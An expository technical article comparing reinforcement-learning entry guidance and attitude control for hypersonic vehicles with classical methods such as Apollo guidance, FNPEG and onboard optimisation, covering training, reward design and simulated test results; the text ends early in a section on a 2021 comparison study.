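# Reinforcement learning control of hypersonic and atmospheric vehicles, and how it is evaluated against classical guidance

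## Entry, landing and flight control, and the classical methods in use

Atmospheric entry is the unpowered flight of a spacecraft from the edge of an atmosphere down to the start of landing. A vehicle returning from low Earth orbit starts entry at about 7.8 km/s, more than twenty times the speed of sound. It has to use air resistance to lose nearly all of that speed and still arrive close to a chosen spot. Most of an entry from orbit is hypersonic, meaning faster than about five times the speed of sound.

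In classical guidance, used since the 1960s, engineers write the steering laws for such flights from a model of how the vehicle moves. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score, to train neural networks to give the steering commands. These networks need to be compared with classical methods that already perform well. One such method guided the Curiosity rover to a landing on Mars about 2 km from its target, and another guided the Orion capsule, returning from the Moon, to within 2 nautical miles of its target splashdown point.

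### Steering with lift

An entry vehicle steers with lift. Even a blunt capsule produces some if it flies at a slight angle to the oncoming air; Curiosity's capsule had a lift-to-drag ratio of 0.24. A capsule has little control over how much lift it produces, but it can roll to change the lift's direction. The bank angle, σ, measures how far the lift is tilted from vertical. At 0° all the lift points up, so the vehicle stays in thin air longer and flies farther. At 180° the lift pulls the vehicle down into denser air, where greater drag shortens the flight.

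For a point mass over a spherical planet, leaving out the planet's rotation, the speed v and the flight-path angle γ (the slope of the path, negative in descent) change as follows:

dv/dt = −D − g sin γ

dγ/dt = [L cos σ + (v²/r − g) cos γ] / v

Here L and D are the accelerations from lift and drag, g is gravity and r is the distance from the planet's centre. Four more equations, for altitude, latitude, longitude and heading, complete a three-degree-of-freedom simulation, which tracks the vehicle's position but not its rotation. *Auto-tuned Primal-dual Successive Convexification for Hypersonic Reentry Guidance* (Mceowen, Calderone and colleagues, 2024) uses the full set of equations, with terms for the Earth's rotation. A six-degree-of-freedom simulation also models the vehicle's rotation.

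The bank angle does not appear in the equation for speed, so guidance brakes the vehicle indirectly, by bending its path into denser or thinner air to change the drag. The term v²/r is how much the vehicle's motion around the curved planet offsets gravity. At 7 km/s and an altitude of 65 km, it is 7.6 m/s² against a gravity of 9.6 m/s², so about 2 m/s² of upward lift keeps a shallow descent from steepening. Guidance has little control over the path late in an entry, because the vehicle needs much more lift as it slows. At 3 km/s it needs more than 8 m/s², and a vehicle that cannot produce that much descends ever more steeply whatever its guidance commands.

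Banking also turns the vehicle's path to one side. A capsule that needs 60° of bank to cover the right distance would drift steadily off course if it held that angle, so from time to time it rolls to the same angle on the other side, a maneuver called a bank reversal. Roughly, the size of the bank angle controls how far the vehicle flies, and its sign controls the heading.

### Heating, pressure and load

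The air that slows a vehicle also heats it and presses on it, and guidance must keep both effects within limits, called path constraints, throughout the flight. The usual three are on heating rate, which the heat shield must survive; dynamic pressure, which loads the skin and control surfaces; and total aerodynamic acceleration, which the structure and any crew must bear.

Dynamic pressure is q = ½ρv², where ρ is the air density. Palmer and Rao (2026), in *Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry*, model a winged reusable launch vehicle with limits of 16.4 kPa on dynamic pressure, 0.85 MW/m² on heating rate and 2.5 g on acceleration. Their density model gives about 0.00016 kg/m³ at 65 km. At 7 km/s that makes

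q = ½ × 0.000157 × 7000² ≈ 3,900 Pa, or 3.9 kPa,

less than a quarter of the limit. The heating rate at the same moment is another matter. In their model it grows with the square root of density but with the cube of speed, and it comes to about 0.75 MW/m², close to nine tenths of its limit. Heating therefore tends to bite early, high up and fast, while pressure and load peak later in thicker air. A trajectory that is comfortable on one constraint can be close to breaking another.

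Load limits depend on what the vehicle carries. In *Mars Science Laboratory Entry Guidance*, Mendeck and Craig worked with a structure rated to 15 g for Curiosity and kept the expected peak below 13 g to leave a margin for worse-than-expected conditions. Designers of crewed Mars vehicles usually work to 4 g, because the crew will have spent months in weightlessness. Entry must also end within limits on speed, dynamic pressure and altitude. Curiosity's parachute could open only between Mach 1.1 and 2.2, at a dynamic pressure between 250 and 850 Pa, and at least 4 km above the ground to leave time for the rest of the landing.

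The entry path can affect the heat shield in ways that a single limit on heating rate does not capture. Artemis I, Orion's uncrewed lunar flight of 2022, made a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere, climbing out and coming in again. Its heat shield charred and cracked more than engineers had expected. According to WRTV's *New reentry strategy guides Artemis II’s historic return to Earth*, NASA planned a more direct path for the crewed Artemis II, which reduced the choice of landing zones. NASA (2026) has since confirmed, after further analysis of the data, that the Artemis II shield performed as expected.

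### Guidance and control

Guidance determines the path or attitude the vehicle should follow to reach its goal. Control fires the thrusters or moves the control surfaces to carry out guidance commands. The boundary is clear in entry, where guidance outputs a bank angle and control rolls the vehicle to that angle and holds it there.

Guidance runs more slowly than control because a vehicle's path changes more slowly than its attitude. In *Mid-Lift-to-Drag Ratio Rigid Vehicle 6-DOF EDL Performance*, Johnson, Lu and Cerimele simulated a 62-tonne Mars lander with entry guidance running once a second and control running 25 times a second. The distinction also matters for learned systems. A network that picks bank angles solves a different problem from one that moves flaps, so each needs to be compared with a different classical method.

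### Following a stored trajectory

The oldest method still in use stores a reference trajectory before flight and corrects deviations from it. NASA developed it for Apollo, and Curiosity used a law derived from the final phase of Apollo's in August 2012. Mendeck and McGrew describe how it works in *Post-Flight EDL Entry Guidance Performance of the 2011 Mars Science Laboratory Mission*.

Before the flight, engineers choose a reference trajectory and tabulate its drag, altitude rate and remaining distance at each speed. They also compute sensitivities, which are how much farther the vehicle will fly for each unit of error in drag or altitude rate. In flight, the computer repeats three steps.

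1. It predicts the distance the vehicle will cover from its present state: R_p = R_ref + (∂R/∂D)(D − D_ref) + (∂R/∂ṙ)(ṙ − ṙ_ref). Less drag than the reference means a longer flight, and so does a higher altitude rate.
2. It compares that prediction with the actual distance to the target and converts the difference into a change in the vertical part of the lift. A gain larger than one, the "overcontrol" gain, makes the correction deliberately too strong, because the vehicle responds slowly and the sensitivities are only approximate.
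3. It turns the vertical lift into a bank angle. If the law asks for half of the available lift to point upward, the bank angle is the one whose cosine is one half, 60°.

Under a separate rule, the vehicle reverses its bank when the sideways error exceeds a threshold that narrows as the vehicle slows. Below 1,100 m/s, Curiosity stopped correcting its range and only steered towards the target, keeping its bank angle to 30° or less so that most of the lift still supported the vehicle.

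This guidance needs only table lookups and a little arithmetic, so it fitted in an Apollo computer. Curiosity made three bank reversals in a range-control phase of about a minute and a half and landed 2.2 km from its expected touchdown point, well inside the predicted ellipse of 19.1 by 6.9 km. Mendeck and McGrew attributed the miss to a suspected tailwind and the short time left after the last reversal.

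Most of the work is done on the ground before flight. Changing the reference trajectory in the last week before landing would have meant uploading and checking several thousand parameters, so the team prepared and certified three sets of sensitivities months ahead. It chose the reference mainly for the altitude at which the parachute would open, while keeping guidance errors small. An "Apollo" baseline therefore depends on extensive tuning as well as the guidance law, and the same law with careless tuning is a much weaker baseline.

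A more general way of following a stored trajectory is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Let δx be the departure of the vehicle's state from the reference and δu a correction to the stored command. Close to the reference the departure obeys, approximately, a linear equation, d(δx)/dt = A δx + B δu. The designer chooses two weighting matrices, Q for errors and R for effort, and looks for the corrections that minimise

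J = ∫ (δxᵀQ δx + δuᵀR δu) dt.

The solution is the feedback law δu = −K δx, with gain matrix K = R⁻¹BᵀP. P comes from integrating the Riccati matrix equation backwards from the end of the flight. Since A and B change along the trajectory, the computer stores K as a table too. Apollo guidance uses its sensitivities to estimate where the vehicle will end up, while LQR uses its gains to return the vehicle to the stored path in the way that minimizes the LQR objective. Both lose accuracy far from the reference, where the linear equation no longer describes the flight. Anderson and Braun, in *Guidance Trades for High Ballistic Coefficient Mars Lander Trajectories*, count the reliance on gains and linear approximations as a drawback that numerical prediction avoids.

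### Predicting the rest of the flight

A predictor-corrector simulates the remaining flight on board instead of using sensitivities. The version used most often in comparisons is the Fully Numerical Predictor-corrector Entry Guidance (FNPEG). At each update, it assumes that the size of the bank angle will vary linearly with the vehicle's energy, from a present value σ₀ to a fixed final value set by the designer, so only σ₀ is unknown. The computer integrates the equations of motion to the energy at which entry should end, calculates the range error, adjusts σ₀ and integrates again until the error is negligible. It then commands that bank angle and repeats the process a second later from the new state.

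The method needs far less preparation than Apollo's but far more computing. Johnson, Lu and Stachowiak, in *Automated Re-entry System using FNPEG*, adapted it to run on a flight processor about ten times slower than a desktop computer. They cut the number of calls to the numerical integrator between entry and parachute deployment from 125,141 to 33,905 by using a scheme that takes long steps where little changes. They also used the prediction to decide when to reverse the bank. The vehicle first reverses when its sideways error reaches half of what it could still correct, and this fraction rises to one at the last reversal.

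They then ran a Monte Carlo campaign, a large set of simulated flights in which the air, the vehicle and the starting state vary randomly from their expected values (dispersions). Across 1,000 flights of a small capsule returning to Earth, the miss distance at parachute deployment was 1.2 km at the 99.7% level, against a requirement of 5 km.

Predictor-correctors have also guided a real spacecraft back to Earth. In *Orion Artemis I Entry Performance*, Rea, McNamara and Kane describe a hybrid that used numerical prediction for the long skip and the Apollo final phase for the second entry. The predictor could run up to five iterations per update. It used all five on its first update, but needed only one to three within a few updates. The software also compared measured deceleration with its model and corrected the model during flight. These corrections mattered because the air was about 10%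 thinner than the standard atmosphere and the capsule's lift-to-drag ratio was about 5% lower than predicted. Orion splashed down 2 nautical miles from its target, within the required 5.4.

However, the prediction is only as accurate as the onboard model. Mceowen and colleagues also point out that the basic method doesn't naturally handle path constraints, because it solves only for a miss distance. Designers have to add limits on heating or load separately. Orion, for instance, had separate logic to override the bank command if the load was about to get too high.

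### Optimising again and again

Another approach includes the constraints in the optimisation. The computer solves for the best trajectory from the present state to the end of the flight, subject to the equations of motion and every limit. The vehicle flies the first few seconds of that solution, then the computer solves again from the vehicle's actual state. Palmer and Rao do this every 15 seconds. They represent the trajectory by its values at a finite set of points, which turns the problem into a large but standard numerical optimisation, and they use each solution as the first guess for the next.

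In their results, the optimal path for a vehicle trying to fly as far sideways as possible runs exactly along the heating limit for more than nine minutes. A small error in air density is then enough to push the vehicle over the limit. The next optimisation has no solution because it starts from a state that already breaks a constraint, so the vehicle continues with old commands. This happened in all 1,000 simulated flights of the plain method, for an average of 35 updates per flight.

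Two penalties together removed every violation. One switches on when heating passes 90% of its limit and pushes the path away from that limit, and the other damps oscillations. The average final latitude, used to measure sideways reach, fell only from 34.0° to 33.9°. The test was mild, however, because the only dispersion was in air density, with a standard deviation of 1%, and it was constant through each flight. By comparison, Artemis I flew through air whose density was 10% off the standard model.

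Solving took 0.44 seconds on average on a 2023 laptop. At that average, a processor ten times slower would still keep up with a 15-second cycle. But the standard deviation was 0.86 seconds, so some solutions took much longer, and a flight computer has to be fast enough for those.

Mceowen and colleagues use a related approach, replacing the hard problem with a sequence of convex problems, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Convergence often depends on a good initial trajectory and on penalty weights that engineers have usually tuned by hand. Their method sets the weights automatically, though classical guidance still seems to need tuning elsewhere.

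### The inner loop

All of these rely on an inner loop, the controller that holds the vehicle at the commanded attitude. The usual design multiplies the attitude error and the rotation rate by gains and turns the result into thruster firings or flap movements. No single set of gains works for a whole entry, because the torque from a flap is proportional to dynamic pressure. The same deflection produces four times as much torque at 16 kPa as at 4 kPa. Engineers therefore change the gains as flight conditions change, which is called gain scheduling.

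Orion's controller ran 40 times a second. It subtracted the actual attitude from the commanded one, scaled the error to get a desired rotation rate, and fired thrusters until the capsule reached that rate. Its gains were constant outside the atmosphere. Inside, they varied with velocity, with separate settings for hypersonic, supersonic, transonic and subsonic flight. The controller used measured acceleration to switch between constant and scheduled gains. The capsule is stable at hypersonic speed but not below the speed of sound, where Rea and colleagues saw noticeably more thruster firings.

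For the large Mars lander, Johnson and colleagues instead compute the gains in flight. The designer specifies how fast (ω) and how well damped (ξ) the response should be, as in the equation α̈ + 2ξωα̇ + ω²α = 0, where α is a small departure in the angle of attack. The software then calculates the gains that produce this response at the current estimate of dynamic pressure. With either method, the designer has to know in advance how the vehicle behaves in each regime.

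### Apollo against FNPEG

Classical guidance laws differ in performance. In *Apollo vs FNPEG Entry Terminal Point Guidance Comparisons*, published in July 2026, NASA engineers McGrew, Rea and Johnson directly compared the Apollo and FNPEG laws in an established six-degree-of-freedom simulation of a Mars mission with a low-lift capsule and a parachute. The Apollo law needs a lot of tuning, so they wanted a law that would be simpler to operate on future human missions.

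Compared with the Apollo law, FNPEG cut the downrange spread of the ellipse by about half, but it ended entry about 2 km lower, which raised concerns about the loads on the parachute as it opens. Curiosity's minimum parachute deployment height was 4 km above the ground. McGrew and colleagues suggest that an extra term to shape the bank angle midway through the flight might recover the lost altitude, bringing FNPEG closer to what the Apollo law achieves with its carefully shaped reference.

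An earlier comparison by Anderson and Braun instead found the Apollo law more accurate than FNPEG. In 1,000 simulated Mars entries, 99% of flights came within 7 km of the intended range at the start of the propulsive descent under the Apollo law, and within 35 km under FNPEG. Their vehicle was much heavier for its size than Curiosity's capsule and landed on rockets without a parachute, and the simulation ignored sideways motion. The 35 km figure largely reflects how they implemented FNPEG. They attributed most of the error to simplifications in its onboard model, which left out the planet's rotation and treated gravity as constant, and the error shrank when they changed the energy variable that the predictor uses.

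Johnson and colleagues, who developed FNPEG, acknowledge that studies for Mars have generally favoured an optimised reference profile when the model is very uncertain. They see the strongest case for the predictor-corrector on Earth, where the atmosphere is better known. The 2026 result does not settle that argument, but it shows that the ranking changes with the vehicle, the implementation and the quantity measured. A claim that a neural network beats "classical guidance" on miss distance therefore means little unless the reader knows which classical law it beat, who tuned that law, and the altitude, heating and load in the same flights.

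### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces a steering law through trial and error, which for entry takes place in simulated flights. Each complete flight is an episode. At every step, the simulator supplies the vehicle's state, which includes altitude, speed, flight-path angle, distance to the target and whatever else the designer chooses. The policy, usually a neural network, maps that state to an action, such as a bank angle. The simulator then moves the vehicle forward and returns a reward, a number that might rise as the miss distance shrinks and fall when heating exceeds its limit. Over thousands or millions of episodes, training adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of rewards per episode. Designers use different training algorithms and reward formulas, and both choices affect the resulting steering law.

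One attraction of reinforcement learning is that the trained network needs little computing time in flight. FNPEG integrates the rest of the flight several times at each update, and an onboard optimiser solves a large numerical problem whose running time varies between updates. A trained network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each command. With eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, it needs fewer than 5,000 multiplications. The computationally heavy search for a good policy is done on the ground before the flight.

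Reinforcement learning is also attractive for off-nominal flight, such as when the air is thinner than expected, a flap is damaged, or a capsule has less lift than predicted. A stored trajectory is less useful far from the conditions its designers assumed, and a predictor needs a roughly correct model. A network can train on flights with all of these problems, and one with memory can, in principle, infer atmospheric conditions from the last few seconds of flight, much as Orion's software did with an explicit density estimate. How well such a policy handles problems absent from its training is an open question. The network also has no built-in way to enforce a heating limit. A penalty in the reward discourages violations during training, whereas Palmer and Rao's optimiser imposes the limit as a hard constraint, and even that failed in all 1,000 flights until they added a margin.

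## How a learned guidance or control law is trained

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing the Reusability Flight Experiment (ReFEx), a winged vehicle 2.7 m long and weighing about 400 kg, to practise the return of a reusable launcher stage. A sounding rocket takes it to about Mach 5.7, which is barely hypersonic, and DLR planned its first flight for late 2026. In *Machine Learning-based Reentry Guidance for the ReFEx Mission*, Cadamuro (2025) trained a neural network to take over part of the vehicle's guidance and describes the training in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

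DLR's classical guidance for ReFEx has two stages. Above the atmosphere, the onboard computer plans a trajectory and tabulates the angle of attack and bank angle that should produce it. During entry, it revises those commands every two seconds by taking one optimisation step. Without these revisions, about 26% of simulated flights missed the required end point. Cadamuro kept the initial plan and trained the network to supply the revisions.

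### Inputs, commands and episodes

The network receives 13 numbers. Six describe the vehicle's state: altitude, longitude, latitude, speed, flight-path angle and heading. Six more give the difference between each of these and its planned value at the same energy. The last is the energy, which indicates how much of the flight remains. An earlier version that used only the absolute state did poorly, probably because the unguided rocket releases ReFEx in such varied states. The differences alone would not be enough, since a network that only tracked the plan could never be more accurate than the plan.

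The network outputs corrections to the planned angle of attack and bank angle. Before the corrected commands take effect, the simulator keeps the angle of attack inside a corridor where the control surfaces can hold the vehicle steady and caps how quickly both angles can change.

An episode starts at about 60 km altitude, where the air becomes thick enough for the control surfaces to work. It ends when the vehicle's energy falls to a target value, at about 6 km. The flight counts as a success if position and velocity are then within set tolerances.

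### Drawing the training flights

DLR has a detailed six-degree-of-freedom simulator of ReFEx, but it takes about 20 minutes to simulate one flight. Training needs hundreds of thousands of flights, and even 100,000 would take nearly four years on one processor. Cadamuro therefore used a three-degree-of-freedom simulator, where training took about 48 hours, and kept the detailed one for testing.

Each training flight has its own air density, wind, vehicle mass, aerodynamic coefficients and starting state. Cadamuro generated 1,000 such combinations and set half aside for testing. Cadamuro measured how severe each one was by flying it with the uncorrected plan and recording the final error. A selection algorithm then picked smaller training sets that covered the range of starting states and severity. The simulator also added errors to the navigation data so that the network would not rely on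 perfect measurements.

Training set size made little visible difference. Networks trained on 25, 60 and 500 combinations succeeded in 97, 98 and 98 of 100 flights in the detailed simulator, although 100 flights are too few to distinguish policies with such similar success rates.

Leaving out the random variation does much more harm. Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, trained networks for the inner loop of a lifting-body vehicle with flaps and thrusters. At first they randomly varied the commanded trajectory but kept the starting attitude, mass, inertia and flap response constant. Under those conditions, the best network tracked the angle of attack better than a classical controller, but it was considerably less stable when they changed the starting attitude by up to 10°.

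Fabisch and colleagues then randomised the conditions as well, varying the mass by 20% either way, the moments of inertia by 10%, and the vehicle's principal axes by up to 10° from their expected directions. They also tried selecting training cases deliberately, for example by giving the hardest first, but this did no better than drawing them uniformly at random. The hardest cases, those with slow flaps, disrupted training enough that the team trained only on fairly fast flaps and kept the slow ones for testing.

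Randomising training over a wider range of conditions can worsen performance in the conditions the vehicle will most probably meet, because a network without memory has to learn one response that works tolerably across the whole range. In tests by Fabisch and colleagues, networks trained this way had a median angle-of-attack error of 0.10° to 0.12°, against 0.05° for the classical controller, but they made far fewer large errors.

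### Composing the reward

At each step of a ReFEx flight, the simulator computes a reward from several terms:

R = c (R_alt + R_lon + R_lat) + R_corr + R_smooth + R_sat + R_terminal

The three terms in brackets reward the vehicle for staying near the planned altitude, longitude and latitude. Outside the region where DLR has reliable aerodynamic data, the factor c shrinks that reward and R_corr subtracts a further penalty. R_smooth penalises rapid changes of command, and R_sat penalises commands that hit their limits. R_terminal, which applies only at the end, is positive if the vehicle arrives within tolerance and otherwise falls with the square of the error.

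The smoothness term shows how a policy can exploit a simplified simulator. In the training simulator, the network succeeded in 99.6% of flights without the term and 99% with it. In the detailed simulator, Cadamuro found that the network trained without the term succeeded in 91 of 100 flights and lost control of the vehicle in eight, while the network trained with it succeeded in 98 and lost control in one. The three-degree-of-freedom model has no rotation, so jittery commands do not hurt performance there, but a real vehicle has to roll and pitch to follow them. The term did not eliminate the problem entirely, and *Validating Online Guidance for Reusability Flight Experiment* (Cadamuro, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) still lists non-smooth commands among the drawbacks of the learned policy.

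### How PPO changes the network

Cadamuro used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). During training, the network outputs an average command and a spread for each state, and the simulator draws the actual command at random from that distribution. PPO then makes the commands that turned out better more probable.

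To judge a command, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed it:

G_t = R_{t+1} + βR_{t+2} + β²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor β, often about 0.98, gives later rewards less weight. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the average discounted sum of rewards, G_t, from each state. The advantage, A_t, is the actual sum minus the critic's estimate. A positive advantage means that the flight after the command at time t went better than the critic's estimate.

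Let p_t(θ) be the probability density of the command under the new network weights θ, divided by its density under the weights that flew the episode. PPO adjusts θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[ min( p_t(θ) A_t , clip(p_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ].

E is the average over all the commands in a batch of flights. The clip function sets any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.

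Suppose the network proposed an average bank correction of 2° with a standard deviation of 1°, the sampled correction was 3°, and the advantage was positive. Raising the average towards 3° makes that command more probable, which increases its term in the objective until the average reaches about 2.2°, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that, the term stays constant. If the advantage was negative, lowering the average increases the term until the average reaches about 1.8°, where the ratio is 0.8.

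Taking the minimum matters when an update has made a bad command more likely. Suppose the 3° draw was bad, but changes made for other commands have raised the average to 2.5°. The ratio is then about 1.46, and because the advantage is negative, the unclipped term is smaller. PPO therefore keeps the full incentive to reverse the change, even though clipping limits the credit given to a good result from a few flights.

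Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Fly a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Compute the advantage of every command.
3. Make several passes through the batch, changing the weights by small steps that increase J.
4. Discard the batch and fly a new one.

The critic trains in the same passes, and many versions add a small bonus for randomness so that the policy does not converge too early. Clipping removes the incentive for a large policy change but does not prevent one, so some researchers also measure how much the policy has changed and adjust ε and the step size accordingly. After training, Cadamuro switched off the randomness and used only the average command.

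Soft actor-critic, the other algorithm common in this field, stores past flights and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed, so it often needs fewer simulated flights. Its objective, described by Haarnoja et al. in *Soft Actor-Critic*, is the expected reward plus a multiple, called the temperature, of the policy's entropy, which measures how random its commands are. The scale of the reward matters because doubling every reward halves the relative weight of entropy, whereas under the ordinary objective it does not change which policy is best. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) introduced a way to adjust the temperature automatically.

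### Why shaping is needed, and what it costs

The simplest reward for an entry flight, one point for arriving within tolerance and zero otherwise, would be nearly useless at the start of training. If an untrained policy succeeds by luck once in 10,000 flights and each batch holds 60 flights, only about one batch in 167 contains a success. Every flight in the other batches scores zero, so those batches provide no basis for favoring one command over another.

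A lucky success doesn't help much either, because training then raises the probability of every command in that flight, including the bad ones. Separating the good commands from the bad takes many more successes. Discounting makes this worse, because with a discount factor of β = 0.98, a reward 200 steps away counts for less than 2% of its value.

Shaping rewards give the agent points for progress during the flight. In *Adaptive Approach Phase Guidance for a Hypersonic Glider via Reinforcement Meta Learning*, Gaudet, Drozd and colleagues (2021) gave up to one point per step for keeping the velocity close to a hand-designed reference, and 20 points at the end for an accurate arrival. Their simulated flights lasted more than 200 steps. Before discounting, following the reference could therefore earn ten times as many points as arriving accurately, and leaving it completely for 21 steps forfeited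 more points than the arrival bonus provided.

When the reward favours staying near a reference trajectory, training steers the policy away from any better route that departs from the reference for long enough. *A Real-Time and Optimal Hypersonic Entry Guidance Method Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this objection to rewards for tracking a human-designed law, and instead infers part of the reward from a few computed optimal trajectories. Earlier work by Gaudet and colleagues partly answers the objection, because their policy could leave the reference where the path constraints required it. But a policy can respect every constraint and still fly a needlessly long or hot path. The problem is milder for ReFEx, because it plans a new reference for each flight.

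Shaping can avoid this bias by rewarding changes in progress rather than being in a good state. Let Φ be any score for how promising a state is, with Φ = 0 at the end of every flight. If each step adds Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward, the intermediate terms cancel over a flight and leave only −Φ(first state). The policy does not affect this total, so the added reward cannot change which policy is best, but it still gives the algorithm a signal at every step. With discounting, the added reward becomes βΦ(next state) − Φ(present state), and the terms cancel in the same way. The tracking rewards of Cadamuro and of Gaudet and colleagues do not have this form, because they depend at each step on closeness itself rather than on the change in closeness.

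### When breaking a limit pays

ReFEx's reward has no terms for heating, pressure or load, because DLR designed the vehicle to withstand them throughout its flight envelope. Most entry vehicles have less margin, and their rewards commonly subtract a penalty for each violation of a limit. The penalty's weight is hard to choose. Suppose, for example, that the reward for a flight is minus the miss distance in kilometres, minus a weight w times the heating overshoot. The overshoot is the fraction by which heating exceeds its limit, multiplied by the number of seconds spent above that limit.

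| Policy | Miss | Overshoot | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 5 | Reward, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within the limit | 6 km | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 1% over for 10 s | 5 km | 0.1 | −5.1 | −5.5 | −7 |
| 10% over for 20 s | 1 km | 2 | −3 | −11 | −41 |

With a weight of w = 1, training favours the policy that overheats the vehicle most. With w = 5, that policy ranks last, but the policy that slightly exceeds the limit still ranks above the one that obeys it. The policy that obeys the limit ranks first only with the largest weight.

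Even that is not enough when conditions vary, because training maximises average reward. Suppose that with w = 20 a policy gains one point by flying a little closer to the limit and missing by 5 km instead of 6. In one flight out of 50, it meets thin or thick air at the wrong moment and exceeds the limit by 10% for 10 seconds. That flight loses 20 points, but this lowers the average by only 0.4, so training still favours flying closer to the limit. The weight would have to exceed 50 to reverse the ranking. With very large weights, though, a few bad flights dominate each update, and the policy may learn to stay needlessly far from the limit. A high average reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy rarely breaks a constraint, and testers have to count violations separately.

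Gaudet and colleagues ended the episode as soon as the vehicle broke a limit, instead of applying a penalty. This cut off all the positive rewards that would have followed. The policy first learned to avoid excessive heating, which made flights longer and took the vehicle into conditions where it broke the pressure and load limits instead. The policy needed about 10,000 episodes to satisfy all three limits.

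Ending an episode early penalizes the policy only if the rest of the flight would have earned positive reward. If the reward is minus one per second of poor tracking, a flight that tracks poorly for 300 seconds scores −300 and one that fails after ten seconds scores −10, so the policy learns to fail quickly. Fabisch and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by turning the tracking error into a score between 0.001 and 1. They then subtract a penalty for using the thrusters and flaps, so the reward for a step with heavy thruster use can still be negative.

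### What is learned, and what stays fixed in flight

The same training loop can produce quite different controllers. For a tester, the important differences are how much classical guidance or control remains underneath the network and whether any part of the controller changes during flight.

In the simplest design, a network with frozen weights and no memory replaces the guidance law entirely. *A Real-Time and Optimal Hypersonic Entry Guidance Method Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses such a network to turn a simulated reusable launch vehicle's position and velocity directly into a bank angle. The same inputs always give the same command, so a tester can reproduce any failure exactly. But there is no classical law to fall back on, and the tester must examine all the states and dispersions the vehicle could meet, in a more detailed simulator than the one used for training. ReFEx uses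 a similar network, but to correct an onboard plan, so its tests must also include poor plans.

One successful network is weak evidence for the training method. Fabisch and colleagues repeated their initial training ten times from different random starting points for each combination of algorithm and controller design. Cadamuro considered the variation between starting points negligible and did not analyse it. Omitting this analysis is reasonable if the aim is to approve one particular network, which can be tested by itself, but it leaves unknown whether a second training run would produce an equally good one.

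Gaudet and colleagues trained a recurrent policy, a network with a memory made up of numbers that it updates at every step from the latest observations. The network's weights are frozen after training. They varied lift, drag and air density by up to 3% from flight to flight, and in half the cases weakened the response to commands by up to 30%. The network never receives these values, so training for high reward across all of them shapes the memory to infer their effects from how the vehicle responds. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the policy learns in advance how to adapt. *Transformer-based Robust Feedback Guidance for Atmospheric Powered Landing* (Carradori, Sagliano and Mooij, 2025) applies meta-learning to rocket landing with a transformer, a network that can refer back to earlier inputs in a sequence.

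A policy with memory can give different commands in the same state, depending on what came before. Testing therefore has to cover whole histories, not just a grid of states, such as a flap that fails after the memory has adapted to a healthy vehicle, or a sensor that drops out and recovers. Conditions outside the training range need particular attention because there is no guarantee that the memory will work properly there. Gaudet and colleagues tested several such conditions and found path-constraint violations in only one, where they raised the variation in aerodynamics and density from 3% to 10%. Artemis I encountered a density error of that size.

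A learned network can correct or tune a classical control law. Fabisch and colleagues built two such hybrids on a classical controller with scheduled gains. In the first, the network adds its own flap and thruster commands to the classical ones. In the second, it multiplies twelve of the controller's gains by factors between about one half and two. This narrow range made training steadier. When the second hybrid was trained under constant conditions and then tested with different starting attitudes, it was almost as reliable as the classical controller, but its best performance was lower than the first hybrid's.

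After randomised training, three additive hybrids completed 93 to 94 of 100 varied test flights, against 79 for the classical controller alone. Their 98th-percentile error in angle of attack was 0.59° to 0.83°, against 2.96° for the classical controller, but they used the thrusters and flaps more. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controllers, because the engineers designed the classical gains at 21 points along the nominal flight and did not redesign them for the wider conditions. Networks without any classical law completed 98 to 100 flights, but Fabisch and colleagues prefer the additive hybrid because a monitor could switch off its learned part in unfamiliar conditions and leave a controller that engineers can analyse.

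When the network adds a correction to a classical law, the tester must check how large the correction can get, whether the monitor reacts in time, and whether the classical law can recover from the state in which it takes over. Switching to the classical law does not guarantee safety, since it failed to complete 21 of the 100 flights in these tests. When the network tunes gains, the tester can apply ordinary stability analysis to every combination it can select. However, the extreme values of twelve factors alone give 4,096 combinations, and a controller that is stable at each fixed setting can still become unstable if the network moves quickly between settings. Shields, which remove unsafe commands before they take effect, also need their own tests.

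**A controller can also keep learning in flight**, whereas the weights in the first three designs are fixed at launch. Incremental approximate dynamic programming, for example, updates the controller using a local model fitted to recent measurements. This can let the controller adjust to damage that nobody simulated. Gaudet and colleagues chose a network with memory and fixed weights partly because learning in flight can be slow and needs a guarantee that no update will destabilise the vehicle. Fabisch and colleagues regard their gain-tuning hybrid as the best candidate for this kind of learning, but they left the experiments for later.

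If a controller keeps learning in flight, its weights at landing may differ from those at takeoff, so approving a single set of weights is not enough. Testers must also examine how fast the update rule can change the weights, what it does with data from a faulty sensor, and whether the vehicle can stop the learning and restore an earlier version. Steady flight can also be a problem because it provides little information about how the vehicle responds, and the weights may drift until a gust or a maneuver exposes the error.

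## Simulated entry flights against classical guidance

Researchers usually test a trained entry policy by flying it through hundreds or thousands of simulated entries, then flying a baseline controller through similar conditions for comparison. The meaning of the result depends largely on the baseline, and three studies from 2021 to 2025 chose very different ones. One learned policy easily beat a controller that followed a single stored trajectory. Another performed about as well as the guidance DLR designed for its own vehicle, and a third reached slightly more ground than 100 million flights with random commands.

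### A recurrent policy against one stored trajectory

In 2021, Gaudet and colleagues compared their recurrent policy with an LQR tracker that followed a precomputed path. They chose this baseline because planning a trajectory and then tracking it appeared to be common practice. The simulated vehicle was a glider with the Space Shuttle's aerodynamics and a hundredth of its mass and wing area. It started at about 100 km altitude and 7,450 m/s, and had to arrive 8,000 km away at 25 km altitude and 1,500 m/s. The simulation had three degrees of freedom and limits on heating rate, dynamic pressure and load.

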